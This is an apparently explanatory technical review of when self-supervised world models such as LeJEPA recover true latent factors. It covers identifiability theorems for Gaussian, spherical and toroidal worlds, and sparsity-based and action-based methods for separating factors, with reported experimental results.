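Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, ask when this training recovers the factors. They assume N independent factors z₁, …, z_N, each a standard Gaussian, which change between two views according to

z′ᵢ = ρ zᵢ + √(1 − ρ²) ηᵢ

Here ηᵢ is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a factor's values in the two views. It is the same for every factor. An unknown reversible function turns the factors into an observation, and the encoder turns the observation into N latent coordinates. Let h be the combined map from factors to latent state. The theorem considers every h whose output is a standard Gaussian in N dimensions. The alignment loss is then at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches this minimum only if

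h(z) = Qz

where Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

The proof starts by rewriting the loss. Each latent coordinate has variance 1, so its average squared change between views is 2 minus twice its correlation across the views. The loss is therefore lowest for the code whose coordinates are most correlated from one view to the other.

Klindt and colleagues find it by splitting each coordinate into Hermite polynomials. The first three are x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution, and sums of them can represent any function with finite variance. A coordinate's variance therefore divides into a linear share w₁, a quadratic share w₂, a cubic share w₃ and so on, which add to 1. Products of different factors count by their total degree, so z₁z₂ is quadratic.

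Moving from one view to the next shrinks a polynomial of degree k by ρᵏ. The quadratic case is easy to check. Given z, the next value z′ has mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ², so the expected value of z′² − 1 is

ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1)

The correlation of a whole coordinate across views is therefore

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

Because ρ is less than 1, the correlation is largest when a feature is purely linear. With ρ = 0.9, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9, a quadratic one 0.81 and a cubic one 0.729. A feature that is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, which is lower than the linear feature's 0.9. So every coordinate of the best code is a weighted sum of the factors. Since the coordinates must also be uncorrelated with variance 1, the weights form an orthogonal matrix.

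Both terms are necessary. Suppose a map rotates each point of a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud about the centre by an angle proportional to the point's distance from the centre. This twists the cloud into a spiral without changing its distribution, so SIGReg can't detect the twist, though alignment penalises it. However, the proof uses only the means, variances and covariances of the latent coordinates, so in a Gaussian world a loss that fixes just these would give the same guarantee.

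The guarantee is stronger than recovery up to any invertible linear map, because an orthogonal matrix preserves distances. If the learned transition is also right, a planner that scores plans by squared latent distance, as LeWM's does, would rank them the same way it would using the true factors. But the orthogonal matrix can still mix the factors, and *SplitJEPA* (2026) points out that it can even mix a group that should stay fixed between views with a group that should vary.

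### The converse and the approximate version

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, which keeps three of the assumptions: the factors are independent, both views have the same distribution, and the noise added to a factor doesn't depend on its value. If training constrains only the variances and covariances of the latent coordinates, and every optimal code is linear, then the factors must be Gaussian.

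Of all functions of a factor, the one most correlated across views is monotonic for any distribution, but it is linear only for a Gaussian. For other distributions, it may still be nearly linear. For example, if a factor drifts at random between walls at −1 and 1, the function is sin(πx/2), which flattens near the walls, but a straight line still explains 98.6% of its variance.

If training also enforced an exactly Gaussian latent distribution, the converse would follow immediately, because an invertible linear map can't turn a non-Gaussian distribution into a Gaussian one. This suggests matching the target latent distribution to the distribution of the world's factors. An appendix to the paper proves that if the two distributions must be equal, whatever the factors' distribution is, the best code is a rotation or reflection, possibly with a shift, that leaves the distribution unchanged.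 The proof assumes that the views differ only minutely and that the code is smooth and reversible.

Real training never reaches the exact optimum. For a Gaussian world, Klindt and colleagues show that some orthogonal Q satisfies

average of ‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

δ is the excess alignment loss over that of a linear code with the same total variance, and ε measures how far the latent covariances are from the required ones. The 80/20 feature has an alignment loss of 0.236, compared with 0.2 for a linear feature, so δ = 0.036 and D = 0.2, which is exactly the quadratic share. The bound is 0.24, close to the actual error of 0.21.

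The denominator is small when the two views are nearly identical, because linear and quadratic features then both barely change between views. At ρ = 0.99, the same excess loss allows D to be nine times as large as at ρ = 0.9.

### Recovery in simulated worlds

To test the theorem, Klindt and colleagues passed Gaussian factors through a random reversible network and trained an encoder with the architecture of that network's inverse, so the encoder was capable of inverting the network exactly. Linear probes of the raw observations predicted the factors with an R² of 0.73–0.78. Linear probes of the latent states reached an R² above 0.999 for every size tested from 2 to 2,048 factors. With 4,096 factors, R² fell to 0.663 at a batch size of 256, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 raised it to 0.9994. Klindt and colleagues attribute the drop to a batch smaller than the number of dimensions,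 but the batch was also smaller than the number of dimensions at 512, 1,024 and 2,048 factors, where training succeeded.

VICReg, an older method that constrains only variances and covariances, did equally well up to 2,048 factors, as the proof predicts. How the loss terms were weighted mattered more. In two-dimensional tests, giving SIGReg half the total weight reduced R² to about zero, because many scrambled codes are also Gaussian.

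The theorem assumes the same number of latent coordinates as factors. In a test with eight factors and fewer coordinates, the encoder kept as many directions as it had coordinates and dropped the rest. When there were more coordinates than factors, the spare ones collapsed in one simulated world but encoded nonlinear functions of the factors in another. The theorem therefore does not cover LeWM, which has 192 coordinates for a handful of factors.

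It also has a transition that depends on actions, which the theorem leaves out. Klindt and colleagues added a learned predictor between the two views, without actions, and recovery barely changed (an R² of 0.987 with a linear predictor, 0.988 with a small network and 0.989 with none). They have not proved recovery for this case, because a flexible predictor could compensate for a distorted code. LeWM's failure on the nonlinearly mixed cart states described earlier doesn't contradict the theorem, because the cart moves without noise and in response to actions.

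### Reacher from random poses and from a policy

The next test used images of Reacher, the two-jointed arm. The factors were the shoulder and wrist angles, and the encoder had two outputs. In one condition, the researchers placed the simulated arm directly in Gaussian-distributed poses. At ρ = 0.99, R² was 0.95 both from latent to factor and from factor to latent.

In the other condition, the pairs came from recordings of a trained policy, with the two frames a fixed number of steps apart:

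| Steps apart | Correlation across views, shoulder / wrist | R², latent to shoulder | R², latent to wrist | R², factors to latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 0.999 / 0.996 | 0.73 | 0.01 | −0.47 |
| 4 | 0.997 / 0.991 | 0.51 | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| 8 | 0.992 / 0.982 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.981 / 0.963 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 32 | 0.959 / 0.928 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
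| 64 | 0.915 / 0.863 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

The paper's summary is that total R² never exceeds 0.5, which is true of the last column. But reading the joints means predicting factors from latents, and in that direction the best encoder averages 0.79. That is clearly worse than 0.95, but most of the information is linearly readable. The low score for predicting latents from factors means that the latent coordinates also vary in ways that no weighted sum of the two angles explains.

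The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of non-Gaussian factors. Klindt and colleagues scored every encoder on the same Gaussian-distributed poses, so only the encoders trained on policy data were tested on unfamiliar images. Also, 13.6% of the recorded shoulder angles were beyond ±180°, where identical images can have different labels.

The joints also moved at different rates. If one factor has correlation ρ₁ across views and another has ρ₂, a quadratic function of the first has correlation ρ₁². When ρ₁² is larger than ρ₂, the encoder does better to store the first factor twice, once plainly and once squared, than to store the second at all. Klindt and colleagues saw encoders do this in simulated Gaussian worlds. In the recordings from two to eight steps apart, the square of the shoulder's correlation exceeds the wrist's correlation (0.992² = 0.984, against 0.982). It doesn't at 32 and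 64 steps, where the wrist is easier to read than the shoulder. The calculation strictly applies only to Gaussian factors, but it may explain part of the wrist's poor scores at short intervals.

The team recommends collecting data by something close to a random walk instead of goal-directed behaviour. They also drew straight lines between pairs of latent states and found the recorded pose nearest to each point on the line. With the encoder trained on Gaussian poses, the arm's path through these poses was about as short as a straight line between the true joint angles, while the encoder trained on policy data gave longer, curved paths.

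### Does training reach the Gaussian?

The theorem assumes a Gaussian distribution. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, tested whether SIGReg can enforce it. They confined batches of 256 codes to 48 of 64 dimensions and adjusted the codes to minimize SIGReg. All of these batches passed the test as Gaussian, as did 90% of those confined to 32 dimensions.

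More random directions did not help, because the limit is the batch size. If the codes fill r of d dimensions evenly, their variance differs from one random direction to another, and the variance of these values is 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)), or 0.010 for 48 of 64 dimensions. Chance alone produces a variance of about 2/n in a batch of n codes, which is 0.008 for 256 codes and 0.002 for 1,024. Das and Chaudhari found that SIGReg did reject the 48-dimensional batches when they contained 1,024 codes.

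They also report that trained LeJEPA encoders have far fewer effective dimensions than coordinates. But Klindt and colleagues found a nearly even spread, at 91% of the maximum, in a LeJEPA model trained on photographs. The two teams measured different models, so both findings may be right.

Das and Chaudhari also argue that the two loss terms conflict on real images. Crops of an ambiguous photograph get codes that disagree more than usual, and the encoder can reduce the alignment loss by making those codes shorter. The length of a code then depends on its direction, whereas in an isotropic Gaussian the two are independent. The conflict doesn't arise in Klindt and colleagues' world, where the noise between views is equally large in every state. When Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with a penalty that allows length to depend on direction, accuracy on a 100-class image task rose from 78.9%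 to 81.0%. This experiment tested classification, not the recovery of factors, but it suggests that the theorem's noise assumption fails for photographs.

### Worlds made of directions and angles

A heading wraps around, so it can't be Gaussian. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis et al., 2026) extends the theorem to states on a curved surface M inside ordinary d-dimensional space. For a heading, M is the circle of points (cos θ, sin θ). Each pair of views is generated by moving the state randomly along M for a fixed time. The training target is the true distribution of states on M, which must have mean zero and equal variance in all d coordinates, with no correlation between them.

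They call a world linearly admissible if it meets three further conditions:

1. The probability of a state depends only on its distance from the origin, and falls with that distance as in a round Gaussian. If all states are equally far from the origin, they must be uniformly distributed.
2. At every point, the surface curves towards the origin in proportion to the part of the position vector that is perpendicular to the surface. Given the first condition, this makes all coordinates lose their correlation at the same rate as the state wanders.
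3. No function of the state keeps its correlation as long as the coordinates do, apart from weighted sums of the coordinates.

In an admissible world, the optimal codes are exactly h(z) = Qz, where Q is an orthogonal matrix that maps M onto itself. Conversely, if all optimal codes are linear and reach the lowest alignment loss that the dynamics allow, the world must be admissible. Gaussian worlds are admissible, but so are uniform distributions on a sphere or on a torus whose circles have equal radii, so the Gaussian is unique only among the flat worlds of the earlier theorem. A torus with unequal radii violates the second condition because the coordinates of its larger circle lose their correlation more slowly.

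Nonlinear codes also lose more correlation on some shapes than on others. If the coordinates keep a correlation of ρ, the best nonlinear code keeps ρ² in a Gaussian world and ρ³ on an ordinary sphere, or 0.81 and 0.729 when ρ = 0.9. The permitted nonlinear error is the excess loss divided by twice the gap between the linear and nonlinear correlations, so at this ρ the same excess loss permits only about half as much nonlinear error on the sphere as in the Gaussian world. The sphere's advantage shrinks as its dimension grows. On a torus with two circles, the best nonlinear code is a product such as cos θ₁ cos θ₂, which keeps ρ², as in the Gaussian case.

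### Nine combinations of world and target

Nicollier and colleagues rendered images of three worlds: a robot at a Gaussian position in a plane, an object seen from a direction on a sphere, and the Reacher arm with both angles uniformly distributed. For each world, they trained encoders to match the latents to each of the three distributions. In the table, the first number is the R² for predicting the factors from the latents, and the second is the R² for predicting the latents from the factors. The factors are the coordinates of the true surface, so each of the arm's two angles is represented by its cosine and sine.

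| True world | Gaussian target, 2 outputs | Sphere target, 3 outputs | Torus target, 4 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.995 / 0.995 | 0.909 / 0.748 | 0.606 / 0.322 |
| Sphere | 0.669 / 0.997 | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.921 / 0.742 |
| Torus | 0.493 / 0.986 | 0.737 / 0.983 | 0.996 / 0.996 |

The matching target scores highest in every row, but the 0.996 for the torus averages only the five successful runs out of ten. The other five averaged 0.597 from latent to factor, so the average for all ten is about 0.80, still higher than for either mismatched target. Nicollier and colleagues suggest that the failed runs may have encoded only one of the two angles. These failures can be detected without labels, because the alignment loss was 0.093 in the failed runs and 0.052 in the successful ones, compared with a theoretical optimum of 0.05.

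The three scores below the diagonal are weaker evidence about shape than they appear, because each is close to the limit set by the number of outputs. The torus has four uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, so a linear readout from two outputs can explain at most two of those four directions, for an average R² of 0.5. The measured value is 0.493. The limit is 0.667 for a sphere read from two outputs and 0.75 for a torus read from three, and the measured values are 0.669 and 0.737. The high scores from factor to latent are consistent with this explanation, since the outputs are nearly linear in the true coordinates but there are too few of them.

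This limit does not apply to the scores above the diagonal, because the encoder has spare outputs there. A Gaussian position is still less readable from a spherical code (0.909) and much less readable from a toroidal one (0.606), so a wrong shape reduces readability even without the limit.

### The same comparison in 128 dimensions

The number of outputs matters less in a larger experiment, whose states lie on a product of two 64-dimensional spheres and take 130 coordinates to describe. Each state gives the starting positions of two interacting particles, and the encoder sees 50 later moments of their motion. R² from latent to factor was 0.967 with the matching target, 0.795 with a 130-dimensional Gaussian and 0.747 with a 128-dimensional one. The 130-dimensional Gaussian has an output for every coordinate, and even 128 outputs would allow an R² of up to 0.985, so the number of outputs can't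 explain the gap.

The training method might account for some of the difference. The Gaussian models used SIGReg, while the matched model used a different penalty and an encoder that scales its outputs to lie on the two spheres. The 130-dimensional Gaussian model reached 0.846 when trained with a penalty more like the matched model's.

The 130-dimensional SIGReg model also appears to have missed its target distribution. If its coordinates had been uncorrelated with equal variance, as the target requires, R² would have been the same in both directions. It was 0.795 from latent to factor and 0.941 from factor to latent, as one would expect if the code had partly collapsed, a fault that Das and Chaudhari found SIGReg slow to detect. In so many dimensions, the true state also looks almost perfectly Gaussian along a random direction, so SIGReg would have pushed the encoder away from it only weakly.

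The four-dimensional version of the experiment is better evidence for the effect of shape. The matching target scored 0.832, and a Gaussian with the same six outputs scored 0.676. The Gaussian model's R² in the other direction was nearly the same, at 0.685, so partial collapse is unlikely to explain its lower score.

### What each shape leaves undetermined

R² can't show whether a code separates the factors, but the theorem can, because it determines the code up to an orthogonal matrix that maps the surface onto itself. Every rotation maps a Gaussian or a sphere onto itself, so a 45° rotation can blend two factors equally, as in the Gaussian example from the section on definitions. Removing this ambiguity takes further information, such as sparse changes or known actions.

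A torus allows much less. Write its states as pairs (u, v), where u = (cos θ₁, sin θ₁) and v = (cos θ₂, sin θ₂), and suppose that Q maps the torus onto itself. The first two coordinates of the result have the form Au + Bv, where A and B are 2 × 2 matrices, and they must again form a point on a circle of radius 1. For all u and v, therefore,

‖Au‖² + ‖Bv‖² + 2(Au)·(Bv) = 1

Replacing v by −v changes only the sign of the last term, so that term must be zero. Every Au is therefore perpendicular to every Bv. If v stays fixed while u goes round its circle, ‖Au‖ must stay constant, which makes A a multiple of a rotation or reflection. The same holds for B. If neither matrix were zero, Au and Bv could each point in any direction in the plane, so they would not always be perpendicular. One matrix is therefore zero, and the first pair of outputs depends on a single angle. The same argument applies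 to the second pair, which must depend on the other angle because Q is invertible.

The encoder can thus swap the two circles, choose where each angle starts, and reverse the direction in which it increases, but it can't mix one angle with the other. It can still mix the cosine and sine of the same angle, which is harmless if one treats each pair as a single factor. The designer fixes the pairs when specifying the target, so nobody has to search for them.

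The same reasoning covers other shapes. The last row relies on Klindt and colleagues' result for nearly identical views, applied to independent factors with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian:

| Target matching the world | Orthogonal maps that preserve it | What the code may still mix |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | All rotations and reflections | All factors |
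| Uniform on a sphere | All rotations and reflections | All components of the direction |
| Uniform on an equal-radius torus | Swaps of circles; rotations and reflections within each | The cosine and sine of one angle |
| Uniform on two equal spheres | A swap of the spheres; rotations and reflections within each | Components within one sphere |
| Independent, identical Laplace factors | Reordering and changes of sign | Nothing |

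The theorem implies that the torus models separate the two angles, but Nicollier and colleagues report no modularity score that would measure this directly. The separation also depends on knowing the shape beforehand and on data that suit it. For a wrap-around world, a designer could assign one circle each to the agent's east–west position, north–south position and heading. The theorem implies that the model would separate all three if every combination were equally common and all three angles drifted at the same rate, but an agent walking towards a goal would make some combinations more common than others.

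The theorem requires equal variances, so it doesn't apply to an agent on an open floor, whose position lies on a plane and whose heading lies on a circle. Suppose the position is Gaussian with variance 1 in each direction. For the heading to lose its correlation at the same rate as the position, its circle needs a radius of 1, but then its cosine and sine each have a variance of only ½.

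## Separating individual factors with sparsity and actions

To undo the unknown rotation that remains in a Gaussian world, researchers have used the way observations depend on each factor, the way factors change over time, and the effects of the agent's actions.

### Footprints on the observations

Dependency-sparsity regularisation (DSReg) uses the observations to separate the factors. Zheng and colleagues start from latent states that equal the true factors up to a rotation, as the LeJEPA theorem guarantees in a Gaussian world, and search for a second rotation that undoes the first. They define a factor's footprint as the set of observed variables, such as pixels, that it affects in at least some states.

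Suppose there are five observed variables. An object's position affects the first three and its colour affects the other two, which makes five dependencies in all. Now rotate the two factors by 45°:

u₁ = (position + colour) / √2

u₂ = (position − colour) / √2

Changing u₁ alone changes both position and colour, so it affects all five variables. The same is true of u₂, and the total rises to ten. The table adds two cases in which the footprints overlap:

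| Footprints | Dependencies, separate factors | Dependencies after a 45° rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Position: 1–3; colour: 4–5 | 5 | 10 |
| Position: 1–3; lighting: 1–5 | 8 | 10 |
| Position: 1–5; lighting: 1–5 | 10 | 10 |

In the first two rows, the separated code has the fewest dependencies. In the last row, both codes have the same number, so counting dependencies can't distinguish them. The main condition of Zheng and colleagues' theorem, Structural Diversity, is therefore that no two factors have the same footprint. One footprint may contain another, as in the second row. Earlier theorems of this kind excluded that case, so they didn't cover any factor that affects the whole picture, such as the lighting.

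The proof uses the fact that a mixed coordinate affects everything that any of its factors affects. For any rotation, one can assign each mixed coordinate a factor it contains, without using any factor twice. Replacing every mixed coordinate with its assigned factor never adds a dependency, and it removes at least one if no two factors affect the same set of things. The rotation with the fewest dependencies therefore has one factor in each coordinate, up to order and sign.

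This argument fails if the factors' effects cancel. If an observed variable equals s₁ + s₂, then changing s₁ − s₂ while holding the sum fixed does not change the variable, so mixing the factors removes a dependency. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that no fixed weighted sum of the factors' effects on a variable is zero in every state. In synthetic tests, making about a tenth of each observed variable nonlinear was enough to bring MCC to 0.9.

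### Estimating the dependencies

Since the true function from factors to observations is unknown, DSReg estimates it piece by piece:

1. Train the encoder and freeze it. Rescale the latent states so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
2. Choose some latent states as anchors and find the nearest neighbours of each.
3. Around each anchor, fit a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) that predicts differences in the observed variables from differences in the latent coordinates. The result is a matrix B, which estimates how strongly each variable responds to each coordinate near that anchor.
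4. Find the rotation R that minimises the average, over anchors, of the sum of the absolute entries of BRᵀ.
5. Apply R to every latent state.

The procedure needs no labels or decoder and works on an already trained encoder. Each anchor needs more neighbours than there are coordinates. Zheng and colleagues recommend 1.5 times as many neighbours as coordinates, which would be 288 for LeWM's 192 coordinates.

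Step 4 adds up absolute values instead of counting dependencies because a sum is easier to minimise, but the sum and the count can rank codes differently. If every effect in the first row of the table has strength 1, the sum is 5 for the separated code and 7.07 for the rotated one, so DSReg correctly favours the separated code. If every effect in the second row also has strength 1, but its sign varies independently from state to state, the sum is 8 for the separated code and still 7.07 for the rotated one. DSReg would then favour the rotated code, even though the footprints differ.

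Equal strengths are an extreme case, and Zheng and colleagues report near-perfect recovery on synthetic worlds with nested footprints. However, they found some random worlds in which the sum favoured a slightly mixed rotation. Refining the answer with a true count closed any remaining gap to exact recovery.

### Recovery before and after the rotation

A rotation can't change the R² from latent to factor, so any improvement has to appear in MCC. The table shows results for encoders trained on rendered images:

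| Images | Factors | R², latent to factor | MCC before | MCC after | Highest possible MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured parts that change in brightness | 8 | 0.918 | 0.625 | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| Objects that move along lanes | 8 | 0.924 | 0.591 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| 3DShapes | 6 | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.921 | 0.928 |

The last column, the square root of R², is an upper limit because no weighted sum of the coordinates can correlate with a factor more strongly than the best linear probe does. DSReg comes so close to this limit that almost all the remaining error must come from the encoder. MCC's known defects matter little here because the factors are independent and each test has as many coordinates as factors. In a separate test with eight factors and up to 32 coordinates, DSReg did as well as a rotation fitted to the true labels, but it required the number of factors in advance.

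The researchers designed the data to suit the method. All the factors are Gaussian and drift at the same rate, as the LeJEPA theorem requires. In the first two rows, each factor also has its own part of the picture, so the footprints barely overlap. 3DShapes, a set of pictures of a coloured object in a room, is a harder test because the object's size, shape and orientation all change the same region. DCI's modularity score rose from 0.30 to 0.90 on 3DShapes.

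DSReg did less well on dSprites, a dataset of simple shape images. Its MCC was 0.60, and a linear probe explained only about 53% of the factors' variance. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the encoder. But with an R² of 0.53, the MCC could have been as high as 0.73, so the choice of rotation may also have lowered the score. The limit is lower, however, if some factors are much easier to read than others.

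Three standard methods that use only the latent states (principal component analysis, Varimax and FastICA) left the factors about as mixed as before. An older sparsity criterion, applied to the same local regressions as DSReg, reached an MCC of 0.76 on 3DShapes and 0.57 on dSprites. The observations therefore supply the information needed to separate the factors, but how a method uses them also matters, at least on 3DShapes.

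### Factors that share a footprint

When two factors in a synthetic world affected exactly the same variables, DSReg separated the pair from all the other factors but not from each other. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the real world "might not produce" identical footprints, but by their definition a very common pair of factors, an object's east–west and north–south position, can have them. If an overhead camera films an object that can move anywhere in the picture, any pixel on the object's edge can change when the object moves east, and in other states the same pixel can change when it moves north. The two factors therefore have the same footprint, and the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

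The practical method may still separate them, because it measures dependencies near each anchor instead of over all states. When a square object moves east, only the pixels along its left and right edges change, and when it moves north, only those along its top and bottom edges do. The sum of absolute effects is therefore lowest for north and east. But if the square is tilted by 45°, the sum is lowest for the diagonals, and if the object is round, the sum is the same for every pair of perpendicular directions. This may partly explain the difficulty with dSprites, where all the factors belong to a single shape moving around the picture.

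### Modules that use only a few coordinates

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether separate coordinates are more useful. Their three simulated environments involve walking between two rooms, pushing a block, and sliding a puck with a robot arm. They mixed the true state with a random rotation, let DSReg estimate the reverse rotation from rendered frames, and compared the two codes on four kinds of task:

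- **Editing.** Change only the coordinate that differs most between a start image and a goal image (two coordinates in one variant). The edit succeeds if the intended factor reaches its goal and the others stay close to where they were.
- **Control.** Fit a linear model to 64 transitions, allowing it at most two inputs for each coordinate it predicts, and use it to rank recorded action sequences.
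- **Prediction.** Fit the same kind of model with one input per coordinate and run it for five steps.
- **Monitoring.** Detect transitions in which the researchers have replaced one factor of the next state with an implausible value.

DSReg improved results on all six probes and did better in nearly every run. On the prediction task, the model that used mixed coordinates did worse than always guessing the average. The gains were smaller with encoders trained from pixels, where five-step R² rose from 0.74 to 0.81 and control error fell from 0.63 to 0.52. Monitoring was already almost perfect.

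The benefit depends on limiting each module to a few coordinates. Readouts and image searches that use the whole latent vector gave the same results before and after the rotation. A planner like LeWM's, which compares whole latent states by distance, would therefore gain nothing from DSReg. Zheng and colleagues have tested the method only in simulated or rendered worlds, not yet on a physical robot.

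### Sparse changes over time

Zheng and colleagues suggest using interventions or changes over time to separate factors with the same footprint. SlowVAE, an earlier method that Klindt, Schott and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses changes over time. It is an image autoencoder that trains on pairs of successive frames and assumes that each factor's change between frames follows a Laplace distribution. In effect, training penalises the sum of absolute changes, Σ|Δzᵢ|, whereas LeJEPA's alignment loss penalises the sum of squared changes.

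Suppose an object moves one unit east. In a separated code, its position changes by (1, 0), and the sum of absolute changes is 1. Rotating the code by 45° makes the change (0.71, 0.71) and the sum 1.41. The sum of squares is 1 in both cases, so the alignment loss doesn't change with the rotation. SlowVAE's reconstruction loss prevents collapse.

Sparsity favours axes that follow the directions in which things usually move. If the object usually moved one unit east and one unit north together, the separated code would score 2 and the rotated code only 1.41. SlowVAE's theorem excludes this case by assuming that the factors change independently, but an agent that walks diagonally to its goal violates that assumption.

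### Sparse mechanisms

Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues proposed a related principle, mechanism sparsity, in 2022. Their model learns the factors together with a graph that has an arrow from each current factor, and from each action, to every factor it influences at the next step. A penalty discourages unnecessary arrows.

*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extends this principle to quantities that stay fixed during an episode, such as the masses of colliding objects. In its simplest example, one parameter affects only the first state variable and another affects only the second. If a model instead stores half the sum and half the difference of the parameters, both variables depend on both stored numbers, so the graph needs four arrows instead of two.

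The mechanism sparsity theorem separates a parameter from the rest if no other parameter influences everything that it influences. DSReg's condition is weaker. Suppose parameter A affects only the first of two variables, and parameter B affects both. Replacing A with A + B adds no dependencies, since the first variable still depends on both coordinates and the second still depends only on B. Mechanism sparsity therefore can't exclude this mixture. DSReg can, despite its weaker condition, because it starts by considering only rotations, which keep the coordinates uncorrelated, and A + B is correlated with B.

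Baumgartner and colleagues also let the graph vary with the state, which suits cases such as two objects whose masses matter only when they collide. They prove that these local graphs determine at least as much as a single graph for all states. Local graphs can help with the grid agent, whose forward step changes x or y depending on its heading. A single graph needs arrows to both coordinates, and on an open floor the code (x + y, x − y) needs just as many. But when the agent faces east, a step changes only x in the original code and both coordinates in the diagonal one. Counting arrows separately for each heading therefore favours x and y. In four synthetic domains, Baumgartner and colleagues' method separated parameters that the comparison methods left mixed, and full separation often required local graphs.

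### What varied actions determine

Using actions to find factors is an old idea. In *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (2018), the effect of an action is a displacement that one can add to the latent state and decode into a predicted image. A newer theorem shows how much actions can determine in a model without sparsity. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend the LeJEPA result to transitions of the form

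sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + Baₜ + noise

where s is the list of true factors and a is the action. They assume that states and actions are jointly Gaussian, that the distribution of states doesn't change over time, and that each observation determines the state. The encoder's output must be a standard Gaussian, and the learned transition must be flexible enough to make the best possible prediction.

One of two further conditions on the data is that even the least predictable direction of the state must be more predictable than any nonlinear feature. If the state and action explain between λ_min and λ_max of the next state's variance, depending on the direction, this requires λ_min > λ_max². Shares of 0.5 and 0.6 satisfy the condition, since 0.5 is more than 0.36, but shares of 0.3 and 0.6 don't. In experiments, the errors changed smoothly across this threshold, so the condition is sufficient, but learning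 doesn't break down at that point.

The other condition is that the action must vary in every direction even when the state is fixed. For example, if a single factor has A = 0.5 and B = 0.2, and the recorded agent always chose a = s, then every recorded transition follows sₜ₊₁ = 0.7sₜ plus noise. A model with A = 0.7 and B = 0 predicts the recordings equally well, but in that model actions have no effect, so it is useless for planning.

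Adding random variation to the actions removes this ambiguity, but only weakly if the variation is small. If the variation has standard deviation σ, a model with an excess squared error of δ on the recorded actions can have an error of δ/σ² on actions that vary with standard deviation 1. With σ = 0.2, that is 25 times as large. Zhang, Guan and colleagues prove that at least one model reaches this error, but not that every model does. In their tests on two-dimensional states observed through four nonlinear functions, more varied actions improved both predictions for unfamiliar actions and the choice of plans.

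Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem recovers the state and the effects of actions only up to a shared rotation Q. The learned state is Qs, and the matrices A and B become QAQᵀ and QB. Separating the factors requires a further constraint, such as a hand-made mask or a sparsity penalty.

### A separate predictor for each factor

Sparsity can also be built into the transition's architecture. *Disentangling Video with Independent Prediction* (2019) uses a separate transition function for each latent factor, which suits objects that never collide. In the trained model, each factor's next value depended mostly on its own previous value, while a comparison model showed no such pattern.

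This architecture doesn't always exclude mixtures of factors. If two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance drift at the same rate, separate predictors for their sum and difference are just as accurate as separate predictors for the factors.

Emerson, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Disentanglement by Prediction*, build the structure into a lookup table. Their Factored-Traversal Twin Autoencoder compares two views of a scene and identifies which factors have changed. A learned table E holds one vector for each value of each factor, and the predicted change is a sum of differences:

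ẑ′ = z + Σₖ (E[k, new value] − E[k, old value])

A factor that stays the same contributes exactly zero, and the order of the changes doesn't matter. Training uses a single reconstruction loss, with no penalty on the distribution of the latent states. Emerson and colleagues evaluate the model on 3DShapes and on MPI3D, a dataset of robot-arm images.

The additive form doesn't by itself determine what counts as a factor. On the five-by-five wrap-around grid, a table indexed by x + y and x − y can represent every move just as well as one indexed by x and y. The table's vectors can also point in any direction, so separate entries need not correspond to separate latent coordinates.

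### Separating blocks instead of every factor

Some methods only divide the latent state into a few blocks, such as movement and appearance, and allow the factors within each block to mix. This is enough for a monitor that just has to ignore the background, but one that needs the position of a particular object still has to find that factor within its block.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *DiLA*, separate spatial structure from visual content in videos that have no action labels. A frozen image encoder supplies the features of each frame, which then follow two pathways:

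1. The structure pathway compresses each frame into a structure state. One network looks at the change between successive structure states and summarises it in 256 numbers, called a latent action. Another network predicts the next structure state from the present one and the latent action.
2. The content pathway keeps a memory of how the scene looks.
3. A decoder combines the predicted structure, the content memory and the first frame's features to predict the next frame's features.

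The latent action is a bottleneck that has room for a summary of the movement but not for the scene's textures, so a structure state full of visual detail would be hard to predict. Training can reduce the prediction error by leaving that detail to the content pathway. Another loss term makes a movement and its reversal correspond to opposite latent actions.

To test whether the bottleneck causes the separation, the researchers removed both networks that use latent actions. The structure states then retained colours and textures. When they combined the structure of one video with the content of another, textures from the first video appeared in the result, which didn't happen in the full model. They also froze the structure state while the content memory continued to update, and the generated video stood still. This shows that the decoder doesn't take movement from the content memory, though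 the memory could still contain movement information that the decoder doesn't use.

Other ablations measured the quality of 16-step rollouts with LPIPS, a score of how different two images look. For the transfer column, the researchers inferred actions from one video, applied them to another, inferred them again from the result and applied them to the original. Lower is better in both columns:

| Version | Rollout | After transfer |
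|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.263 | 0.343 |
| No content pathway | 0.344 | 0.451 |
| Discrete latent actions | 0.334 | 0.442 |
| Latent actions pulled towards a Gaussian | 0.346 | 0.434 |

The version without a content pathway had 646 million trainable parameters against the full model's 123 million, so lack of capacity doesn't explain its poorer results. Tightening the bottleneck to 128 numbers per latent action and a smaller structure state made both rollouts and transfer worse. These scores measure the quality of the predicted video, not how well the blocks are separated. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues state that DiLA does not separate different objects' movements, so the positions of a robot's hand and the cup it is holding may be mixed within the structure state.

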